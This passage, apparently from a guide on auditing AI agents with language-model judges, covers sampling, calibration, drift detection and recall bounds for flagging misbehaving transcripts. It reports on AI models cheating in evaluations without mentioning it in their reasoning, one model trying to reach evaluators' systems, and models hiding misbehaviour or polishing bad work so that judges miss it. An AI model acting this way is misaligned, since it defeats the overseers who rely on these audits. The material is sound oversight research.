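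Saha and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 prompt-response pairs with two small judge models, which had rated each pair 30 times on each of four qualities. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.41 points when the calls were divided evenly and 0.27 with their method. Even division still gave an error of 0.29 after 100,000 calls. They conclude that their method needs about half as many calls as even division. With half the calls, it matched or beat even division in four of the eight combinations of model and quality, and fell somewhat short in the other four.

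An audit team needs to know which side of the cutoff each transcript falls on. Suppose the cutoff is 7, one transcript averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another averages 6.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The method gives the first about 3.5 times as many calls, although its average will almost certainly stay far below 7. The second could fall on either side. Repeated calls therefore belong on borderline transcripts, with more for those whose scores vary most. Saha and colleagues mention sampling near decision boundaries as future work, so nobody seems to have measured the gain.

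Rejudging only the transcripts near the cutoff would take far fewer calls. Fifty calls per item, as in the paper's experiment, would mean 500,000 calls for the invented audit, while four more calls for each of the 464 transcripts scoring 6 or 7 would take 1,856. The team should rejudge both scores, because rejudging only the 7s would leave out any transcript that belongs on the review list but scored 6 by chance.

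But a transcript that scored 3 by bad luck doesn't look borderline after a single call. The team could judge every transcript twice, then make more calls only where the average is near the cutoff or the two scores differ widely.

Averaging the scores from repeated calls works well when a judge's scores vary randomly. If the judge misses the decisive message in most of its calls, the highest score is a better guide than the average, as it is with repeated runs of one scenario. Repeating the call doesn't help when the judge confidently makes the same mistake every time.

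### Second scores and unstated weights

A second score can also break ties. For example, a team could sort the transcripts that score 7 for deception by their score for "concerning". This takes no extra work, but it helps only if the second score adds information, and a halo effect in the judge would mean it adds little.

The closest evidence comes from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a more basic problem with the order of scores. A rubric may list several criteria without weighting them. If one answer is more complete and the other more concise, such a rubric doesn't determine which is better, and a judge that picks one has applied its own weighting.

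To isolate this, the researchers built 4,200 pairs of answers that pass or fail five criteria, and gave six open-weight models the exact results for each criterion. The instructions told the models to name a winner only if it was better on some criterion and worse on none, and banned majority votes and invented weights. The models handled all 2,855 clear cases correctly. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 of these choices stayed with the same answer, and all 577 followed the banned majority vote.

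In a related test, turning on step-by-step reasoning cut such violations to 2 in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a missing rule. When GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, read the answers themselves with no instructions on trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of those, it never stated the weighting its choice required.

An audit rubric can have the same gap. A single score for "concerning" behaviour mixes how harmful an act was with how certain the judge is that it happened, so the reading list depends on weights that nobody on the team chose. Scoring harm and certainty separately avoids this, and severity weighting requires separate scores anyway.

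Pan and colleagues also tested whether such conflicts help reviewers find errors. They used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of AI outputs on four criteria and named an overall winner, so no language-model judge was involved. A simple equal-weights rule produced 26,710 verdicts, and 487 of them favoured the side that people had rejected. The table gives the percentage of those 487 errors that reviewers would have in their pile:

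| Verdicts reviewed first | 1% reviewed | 2% | 5% | 8.3% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin of victory | 3.2 | 6.4 | 16.0 | 26.7 | 64.1 |
| Any conflict between criteria | 5.4 | 10.7 | 26.8 | 44.6 | 63.8 |
| Any conflict, then smallest margin | 6.5 | 13.0 | 32.5 | 54.0 | 74.2 |
| Winner depends on the weights | 6.5 | 13.0 | 32.5 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| Model trained on past errors | 13.1 | 27.1 | 42.9 | 53.8 | 76.3 |

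The fourth row ranks first the 2,222 verdicts (8.3% of the total) whose winner was not clearly ahead under at least one weighting that gave each criterion between 20% and 40%. These verdicts contained 263 of the 487 errors. The trained model did about as well at that budget and twice as well at budgets of 1% and 2%, but it learned from 18,674 earlier verdicts with known outcomes, far more than an audit team is likely to have.

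The second and third rows compare two ways of breaking ties. Criteria conflicted in 2,978 verdicts, so at a review budget of 8.3% the reviewers had to choose among ties. Choosing at random caught 44.6% of the errors, and sorting the ties by margin caught 54.0%. Margin was a weak guide by itself at that budget, but it was useful as a second score for breaking ties.

### Signals from inside the judge

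A team that runs an open-weight judge on its own machines can look behind the score. Gulati and Wunder had three open models solve maths problems and then judge their own answers. They compared two ways of ranking the answers for review. One was the model's probability of "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The other was a probe, a small classifier that they trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity at the moment of the verdict. The test problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, and the harder MATH. In each test, reviewers could check 5% of the answers:

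| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Errors caught by the judge's score | Errors caught by the probe | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
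| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The last column follows from the budget. If half of all answers are wrong, reviewers who check 5% can catch at most about a tenth of the errors. The probe's small gains on MATH are therefore more impressive than they look. In the last row, practically every answer it selected for review was wrong. The second row shows again that AUROC is a poor guide when the budget is small. The judge's score had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), but the probe caught nine percentage points more of the errors.

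The probe's advantage shrank as the review budget grew. With 20% of answers reviewed, the probe was no longer clearly ahead for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K.

The probe's main drawback for auditors is its dependence on training data. Gulati and Wunder trained it on about 7,000 labelled answers per model and dataset. When they trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the judge's plain score was better in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and length limits, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Auditors who change their scenarios every few months would probably have to retrain the probe each time, with far fewer true cases to train on.

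### When the judge or the model changes

Suppose a cutoff of 7 flagged 4% of transcripts in the last audit and flags 6.6% in this one. The new model may behave worse, or the judge may have become stricter after an unannounced update from its provider.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Since neither the items nor their labels change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. A second monitor tracks the scores of new items. If both monitors raise an alarm within a set window, the method attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the alarm on new items unreliable.

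Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 rated AI responses, with a change after the first 300. Replacing one version of the Gemini judge with another moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth item, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items later. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every twentieth item, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the responses had also become worse, but a verdict of "judge" does not report that decline.

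An ordinary significance test, applied constantly to the gap, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, because each check was another chance for a fluke. Li's method uses a test that keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however often the team checks.

An audit team can rescore all its anchors before each audit, and should compare individual scores as well as averages. When Li replaced the judge, the average correctness score moved by less than 0.01, but about 30% of the items received a different score. Such a change could reorder the top 300 while barely moving the average.

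Anchors can't reveal every problem, as the invented audit shows. The team can keep its old cutoff of 7 or its quota of 300 readings:

| Change since the last audit (invented) | Flags at ≥7 | True cases found with the old cutoff | True cases found with 300 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 150 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| Judge scores everything one point higher | 664 | 174 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
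| Model misbehaves five times as often | 980 | 750 of 1,000 | 287 of 1,000 |
| True cases score one point lower | 370 | 120 of 200 | 107 of 200 |

If the judge becomes more severe, the old cutoff makes an unchanged model look worse. The quota hides a rise in misbehaviour unless the team notices how many of the transcripts it reads are true cases. A team can guard against both errors by still reading its quota and, once it has used the anchors to confirm that the judge is stable, also reporting how many transcripts reach the old cutoff. If the judge has changed, the team can have it rescore a sample of last year's transcripts and choose a new cutoff that flags the same share of them as the old one did last year.

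The last row is the most dangerous because it looks like an improvement. The new model misbehaves as often as the old one but less openly, so there are fewer flags and both policies find fewer cases. The anchors would show no change, since they contain the old model's cruder behaviour. The team has to find and label true cases from the new model to notice the problem.

### Recalibrating on a small labelled set

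A team that wants to use the cost rule can convert scores to probabilities with a sample that people have labelled. Logistic recalibration fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b × score))

Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. If a score has a larger share of true cases than the score above it, the method pools the two and gives both the same probability.

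Suppose the invented team reads 50 transcripts at each of five score levels. The curve that fits best has a = 9.7 and b = 1.19, counting 9 and 10 together as 9:

| Score (invented sample) | True cases in 50 readings | Isotonic | Logistic | Actual share in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 7 | 13% | 7% | 9.1% |
| 7 | 6 | 13% | 20% | 15% |
| 8 | 21 | 42% | 45% | 40% |
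| 9–10 | 39 | 78% | 73% | 80% |

By chance, the sample has more true cases at 6 than at 7, so the isotonic method pools the two scores and gives both a rate of 13 in 100. If a miss loses the team four hours, the cost rule's threshold is 8.3%. The team would read the items scored 6 under the isotonic estimate and skip them under the logistic one. The earlier comparison of cutoffs showed that the wrong choice would lose the team only eight hours in total.

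Logistic recalibration is usually safer with few labels, because all 250 readings help to set two numbers. But its curve has a fixed shape, which fits badly if, for example, the judge gives 9s and 10s only to one kind of behaviour. Isotonic recalibration can fit any rising pattern but needs enough readings at every score. Neither method puts a lower score above a higher one, so recalibration can't fix a judge that ranks transcripts badly.

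The number of labels needed depends on how close a score's true share is to the threshold. At a score of 7, about 110 readings would distinguish 15% from 8.3%. At a score of 5, 35 harmless transcripts in a row would rule out 8.3%. At a score of 6, distinguishing 9.1% from 8.3% would take over 5,000 readings, and only 264 such transcripts exist, but a mistake there would matter little. A few hundred labels, mostly near the likely cutoff, should therefore be enough for one behaviour. The 250 readings in the example take 83 hours, though the team would have read many of the higher-scoring transcripts anyway.

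These probabilities hold only for audits with a similar base rate. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the team can adjust them with

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

where odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. If the base rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, a score of 7 goes from a 15% chance of a true case to 1.7%. In the logistic formula only a changes, so a team that expects a new base rate but trusts the judge's error rates can refit that one number with fewer labels.

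The recall rule instead needs confirmed true cases. Measuring a recall of 87% to within about nine percentage points takes 50 of them, and at a base rate of 2%, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many.

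## How many hours to spend below the cutoff

At a cutoff of 6, the invented team never opens 9,336 of its 10,000 transcripts, and 26 of those are true cases. If reviewers read unflagged transcripts at random, they open 359 on average to find one case, which takes 120 hours. Finding one more case among the transcripts scoring exactly 6 takes 3.7 hours. This comparison supports spending no hours below the cutoff, but it depends on the number 26, which is known only because the audit is invented. A real team would see 174 confirmed cases and could not tell from its flags whether it had missed 26 or 2,600.

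The cost rule supports reading below the cutoff only if a miss is worth more than 120 hours, because it counts only the cases found by reading. This can greatly understate the value of a find. If a reviewer discovers sabotage in a transcript that scored 1, the team can correct the rubric and have the judge rescore everything, which takes hardly any reviewer time and may reveal dozens of similar cases.

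### What 299 clean readings prove

Suppose the team wants to show that at most 1% of its unflagged transcripts are true cases. If exactly 1% were, a randomly chosen one would be harmless with probability 0.99, and n in a row would all be harmless with probability 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at 299 readings:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%

If reviewers read 299 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, the team can have 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, because a share of 1% or more would produce that result at most about 1 time in 20. Reading these transcripts takes 100 hours, on top of the 221 hours for the flags.

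The result supports a weaker claim about recall than the figure of 1% suggests. One per cent of 9,336 is 93 transcripts, more than half the number of true flags, so the team can only claim

recall ≥ 174 / (174 + 93) = 65%

although the judge's recall is really 87%. The team may not even get to claim that much. Each random reading has a 0.28% chance of turning up one of the 26 missed cases, so the chance of 299 clean readings is about 43%. Stronger claims take longer to prove and fail more often:

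| Recall to prove at ≥6 (invented audit) | Misses allowed | Clean readings needed | Hours | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 93 | 299 | 100 | 43% |
| 80% | 43 | 642 | 214 | 16% |
| 85% | 30 | 910 | 303 | 7% |

A team can plan to read 473 transcripts and claim a share of at most 1% if it finds no more than one true case. This raises the chance of success to about 62%, and the reading takes 158 hours. The team has to choose this plan before it starts. If it sets out to read 299 transcripts and extends the sample to 473 only after finding a true case, the chance of wrongly passing a share of 1% rises from 5% to almost 8%.

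The team also has to randomly select which transcripts to read. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out, labels on some items don't by themselves determine anything about the rest. If the team picked the 299 shortest transcripts, the other 9,037 could contain any number of true cases.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every true case. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allow for mistakes in a closely related task. They built language-model scanners that search agents' transcripts for flaws in the test itself, such as leaked answers or broken tools. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they assume that people notice 80% of violations and scanners 50%, which requires about 75 transcripts read by people or 120 read by a scanner, with no finds. The general formula is

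clean readings needed = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − share to rule out × reader's recall)

The invented team needs 373 readings instead of 299 if its reviewers recognise 80% of true cases. That rate may be optimistic below the cutoff, because Mohl and colleagues report that their scanners found some problems that human reviewers would have struggled to identify without help, or couldn't have identified at all.

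Twenty minutes per reading is probably too low as well. Reviewers can decide on a flagged transcript quickly because the judge cites the suspicious messages, but a transcript that scored 2 has no such citations. If each transcript is 30,000 tokens long and takes 94 minutes to read in full, 299 readings take 468 hours.

### Dividing the readings among score bands

If the judge is any good, most misses score just below the cutoff. The team can therefore sample each score band separately, then estimate the total with

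estimated misses = sum over bands of (transcripts in band × finds / readings in band)

This estimate is right on average however the team divides its readings among the bands, as long as it reads some transcripts from every band and picks them at random within each. Even large errors in the judge's scores don't bias the estimate, because the scores only determine which band a transcript belongs to.

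For the most precise estimate, statisticians divide readings in proportion to band size times standard deviation, a rule known as Neyman allocation. When a share p of a band are true cases, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)). At a score of 5, where 1.7% are true cases, it is 0.13, and 936 × 0.13 = 121. The same product is 165 for scores of 3 and 4 and 100 for scores of 1 and 2. Dividing 300 readings in those proportions gives the fifth column:

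| Score (invented audit) | Transcripts | True cases | Readings in proportion to size | Readings by size × standard deviation | Misses that one find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 936 | 16 | 30 | 94 | 10 |
| 3–4 | 3,400 | 8 | 109 | 128 | 27 |
| 1–2 | 5,000 | 2 | 161 | 78 | 64 |

Allocating readings in proportion to stratum size gives the estimated number of misses a standard error of 28. Neyman allocation reduces it to 22, which simple random sampling would need about 490 readings to match. An estimate of 26 misses with a standard error of 22 is still imprecise. Reviewers would find about two misses on average, and the estimate would jump by 64 if one of them had a score of 1.

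The best split also depends on the rates the team is trying to estimate. Suppose the target model uses a trick that the judge can't detect, so 50 more true cases score 1 or 2. The best split would then be 46, 62 and 192 readings, with the 192 in the lowest band. A team that relied on its old rates and read only 78 transcripts in that band would have a 44% chance of finding none of the cases there. Reading 161 would lower that chance to 19%.

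For the same reason, Neyman allocation is worse for proving an upper limit on misses. If all 300 readings find no true cases but only 78 came from the lowest band, up to 3.8% of that band (188 transcripts) could still be true cases. The team can then claim a recall of only 48%, compared with 65% if it had spread the readings in proportion to band size.

A large group of low-risk items can contain more errors than a small group of high-risk ones. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks 46,479 machine-translated passages from Pali by estimated risk and has a panel of language models label 500 from each of six risk bands. The panel found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest passages and in 1.8% of the sample from the safest fifth. Applied to the whole fifth, that rate implies about 167 major errors, compared with 140 in the 500 riskiest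 passages. The rates in the three safest bands were 1.4%, 2.2% and 1.8%, so the risk score hardly distinguished among them. Human reviewers might have found different errors than the language models did.

Pinterest samples content for daily measurements of policy violations in a way that avoids fixed bands. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a weight that rises with its risk score and its number of views. For transcripts, which have no views, the weight would be

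weight = scoreᵞ + ε

A larger γ concentrates the sample on high scores, and ε is a floor that keeps every item eligible. Dividing each result by the item's chance of selection removes the bias towards risky items. Items without a score get the median score, so they stay in the draw. An audit team could also assign the median score to transcripts the judge refused to score, or read them all.

Dobi and colleagues set ε below the lowest observed score, which is enough to keep the estimate unbiased but leaves few readings at the lowest scores. A team worried that the judge misses cases needs a higher ε or a fixed number of readings at scores of 1 and 2.

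### Combining the judge's predictions with human readings

The scores can also enter the estimate itself. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of checking a judge once against a convenient set of human ratings, then discarding those ratings and trusting the judge. In Kim's two-stage design, the judge rates every item and people rate a random subsample with known selection probabilities. If every item has the same chance of selection, the estimate comes to

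average prediction for all items + average of (human rating − prediction) in the subsample

If the judge's predictions are too high everywhere, the average difference is negative and corrects them. This is called a doubly robust estimator because it works if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The team sets the selection probabilities itself, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not biased.

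Kim turns this into a formula for the number of human readings. Let n* be the number a team would need without a judge, N the number of items the judge rates, π the share that people also read, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's predictions explain. The two designs are equally precise when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − π)/π × (1 − R²)]

For n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, the formula gives π = 3.2%, or 65 human readings. Each additional machine rating reduces the number of human readings by less, and that number can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

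In the invented audit, if the predictions are the true shares at each score, R² is 0.42 across all 10,000 transcripts. With these predictions, a team could estimate the base rate from about 600 random readings as precisely as it could from 1,000 without them. Below a cutoff of 6, R² is only 0.009. Nearly all the unflagged transcripts are harmless whatever their score, so the predictions explain almost none of the variation and save less than 1% of the readings. The method is therefore much more useful for sampling the whole audit than for sampling only the transcripts the judge passed.

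Kim also recommends more human readings where the judge predicts people's judgments poorly. In one example, the judge's R² is 0.8 on one group of 500 items and 0.3 on another. The most efficient design needs 33 readings from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all, while a badly chosen split of 150 and 45 takes 195 readings to be about as precise. Compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, the saving is at most 13% in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when the judge is moderately good on both groups. Neyman allocation saved more in the invented audit because the share of true cases, and so the standard deviation, differs greatly between bands, whereas Kim's formula assumes the same overall variation in every group.

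The design depends on an R² estimated from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the team plans too few readings. Kim advises using a deliberately low value. This is especially important in an audit, where a small pilot has too few true cases to estimate R² reliably.

### A cutoff with a bound on misses

All these methods check a cutoff the team has already chosen. Conformal risk control instead chooses the cutoff so that the expected miss rate stays within a limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that this guarantee holds for any scoring model, however badly calibrated, as long as loosening the rule never increases the loss. A cutoff meets that condition because lowering it can't turn a correctly flagged item into a miss.

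To limit the share of true cases missed, the team needs a calibration set made up only of true cases, as in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), which uses the method to hold a recall target for detecting false answers. The team has the judge score the n cases, then picks the highest cutoff that satisfies

(calibration cases below the cutoff + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ highest acceptable miss rate

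Suppose the invented team has 50 randomly chosen true cases and wants to miss at most 13%:

| Cutoff (invented calibration set) | Cases below it | Raw miss rate | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥8 | 20 | 40% | 41% |
| ≥7 | 12 | 24% | 25% |
| ≥6 | 6 | 12% | 13.7% |
| ≥5 | 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
| ≥3 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |

A cutoff of 6 meets the limit on the raw miss rate but narrowly fails on the corrected rate, so the team has to use 5, which takes another 312 hours of reading. The extra 1 in the formula treats the next true case as a certain miss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a correction is necessary because the raw miss rate varies from sample to sample, and a team that picks the highest cutoff that seems to pass will favour cutoffs that passed by luck. The correction also means that with fewer than 19 true cases, no cutoff can meet a 5% limit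 and the team has to read everything.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the next true case are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the probability of what the team sees. Then the next case is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so its chance of falling below the cutoff can't exceed the limit. Cases drawn at random from the same audit are exchangeable.

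The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the miss rate for any one cutoff can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines gut polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of a polyp that the model leaves out. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the miss rates followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit.

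A stricter version keeps the miss rate within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare the two versions on monitors that stop a language model in the middle of an unsafe answer, and suggest the stricter one when a single failure is very serious and labelled data are plentiful. With 50 true cases and a limit of 20%, the average version allows up to nine true cases below the cutoff, and the stricter version allows up to five. The invented calibration set has six true cases below 6, so the average version accepts a cutoff of 6, while the stricter version requires 5.

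Limiting false alarms or misses doesn't improve the judge. Schirmer and colleagues held false alarms to chosen levels on two sets of harmful text. Their monitor caught nearly all of the harm when its scoring model had trained on that kind of text, but less than 80% when a general safety model supplied the scores. If a team limits misses instead, a weaker judge leaves reviewers with more flags to check.

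A limit on missed cases can look stricter than it is when it is set as a share of all transcripts instead of a share of true cases. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and allowed to run, with 1% as an example limit. In the invented audit, a limit of 1% of all transcripts would allow 100 misses. A cutoff of 8 would meet that limit while missing 80 of the 200 true cases.

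A new target model can break the guarantee because calibration cases from the old model are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. If the new model's true cases score one point lower, a cutoff of 6 misses 25% of them instead of 13%, and the procedure doesn't detect the change. When the mix of transcripts changes but each kind is as likely to be a true case as before, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the team can correct for the shift by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new audit. This might work for new seeds, but not for a model that has learned to hide its behaviour, because a transcript that looks the same is now more likely to be harmful.

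They also bound the damage from any shift by adding up the distances between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 50 cases, a distance of only 0.02 each adds 100 percentage points to the limit on the miss rate, so the bound is useless. If the team drew its old cases independently of the new ones, the bound needs only one of these distances, and the miss rate can rise by at most two points. But measuring that distance requires true cases from the new model, which the team lacks.

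### How many labels a threshold needs

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a threshold chosen from a small sample fails. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probability. In their setup, the team accepts JEV's verdict if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise asks GPT-6, a stronger and much more expensive judge. They wanted the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's, and compared two ways of choosing it from labelled pairs of answers:

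| Rule for choosing the threshold | Labels | Draws that lost more than two points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss within two points | Any number tried | 40–50% |
| 95% confidence bound on the loss within two points | 96 or 192 | About 5% |
| Same bound, separate thresholds for two benchmarks | 96 | 0.6% |
| Same bound, separate thresholds for two benchmarks | 192 | 0.1% |

More labels didn't fix the first rule, because it is designed to use its full tolerance. Most of the sampled pairs were also easy, so the rule picked a lenient threshold that let errors through on the harder benchmark. Li and colleagues warn that the simulation's results are optimistic for new data because all the draws came from one pool. In a live test on two new sets of questions, with 100 new labels for each, the cautious rule matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on 570 pairs by sending 74% of them to GPT-6.

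An audit team should likewise choose its cutoff using a confidence bound on recall instead of the estimate itself. But 100 labels won't be enough, because only true cases help measure recall, and finding 96 of them in the invented audit takes reading about 4,800 randomly chosen items.

JEV's confident verdicts are like the transcripts below a cutoff, because nobody checks either. On one benchmark, among pairs that JEV judged with a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong in 1.5% of those where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of those where the worse answer was. On long answers without a reference text to check them against, its average confidence was 0.91, but its accuracy was 53.5%, barely better than guessing. A model under audit could exploit the same weakness by writing polished explanations of bad work, and reviewers would discover this only by reading some of the transcripts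 that the judge confidently passed.

### Why known examples overstate recall

Reading runs at random finds so few true cases that most teams test their judge on examples they already have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. The monitor reads the full record of each run and labels the run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and estimated its false-negative rate on cheating that people had identified.

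Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. A setup error made one test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI tells readers to treat its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. It also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

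Treating the rates as lower bounds is wiser than dividing them by the judge's measured recall. That recall is probably too high because, as with METR's reward hacks, the known cases are the noticeable ones. In an invented example, 100 of the 200 true cases are crude and 100 are subtle, and the judge catches 97 of the crude ones and 77 of the subtle ones. If 45 of the team's 50 known examples are crude, the judge's measured recall is about 95%, while its true recall is 87%. The team would then estimate that the judge had missed nine cases instead of 26.

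A rate based on the judge's flags may not be a lower bound if false positives outnumber misses, which can easily happen when true cases are rare. Having people confirm the flags removes this problem.

Tuning and labelling can inflate measured recall further. A team that rewrites its rubric until the judge catches every known example can no longer use those examples to measure recall. Mohl and colleagues guarded against this by using planted flaws only to develop their scanners and testing the finished versions on natural transcripts. But their reviewers could see the scanners' output while labelling the test set, which helped them recognise obscure flaws but probably also made them more likely to overlook flaws the scanners had missed. In an audit, the reviewers who read unflagged transcripts should record their verdicts before seeing the judge's scores.

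Reviewers also need to check what the model did, because it may cheat without mentioning it. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their visible reasoning. When asked afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

### Splitting 100 hours

The invented team has time for 300 readings. It can spend them all on the highest scores or keep some for a random draw from everything else:

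| Highest-scoring readings (invented audit) | Random readings | True cases found | Most true cases left unread if the random readings are clean | Chance that they are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 135 | No limit | – |
| 270 | 30 | 131 | 925 | 81% |
| 240 | 60 | 126 | 475 | 63% |
| 200 | 100 | 121 | 289 | 44% |
| 150 | 150 | 102 | 195 | 22% |

The figures in the fourth column are at 95% confidence. A team that only wants to find cases to fix should use the first row, since each case it reads at random lowers the number it can expect to find.

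It is reasonable to spend 20 hours reading 60 random transcripts from below the cutoff to check for serious gaps in what the judge detects, although this reduces the expected finds by about nine, or 6%. If the judge misses a behaviour that appears in 5% of the remaining transcripts, the sample has about a 95% chance of including an example. Rarer problems are harder to catch, and the chance of finding any of 50 hidden cases is only about one in four. The team can pool the samples from five audits to get 300 readings, but the pooled result limits only the average share of misses across the five models, and the share for one model could be much higher.

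No split of 100 hours can prove high recall. Even if the team reads 150 transcripts below the cutoff and finds no cases, there could still be 195 cases it hasn't read, compared with the 100 or so it found. A developer that wants to publish a recall figure has to set aside separate time for it. Reading every transcript flagged at a cutoff of 6, plus 299 of the others, takes at least 321 hours.

The team could instead draw all 300 at random from the whole audit to estimate how common the behaviour is. It would find about six cases and could report a base rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. This makes sense only if the aim is to publish that rate, because the team would miss almost all the cases it could otherwise have found.

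A second judge can reduce the hours reviewers need to find each missed case below the cutoff. Suppose a different model reads all 9,336 unflagged transcripts, catches half of the 26 misses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers then check 106 transcripts in 35 hours and find 13 cases, which is 2.7 hours per case instead of 120 without the second judge. Reviewers still have to check these transcripts, because counting all 106 as misses would put the share of misses at 1.1%, four times the true figure.

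Such a search can't replace the random readings, because two judges may share their worst mistakes. On the hardest benchmark in the JEV experiment, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. But across three benchmarks, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with a probability of 1, and the two judges were either both right or both wrong on all but two of them. About 50 of the 2,332 were wrong by the benchmarks' labels. Some of those labels were mistaken, but GPT-6 still corrected almost none of the errors JEV made with a probability of 1, and a judge passes a transcript that scores 1 with the same certainty.
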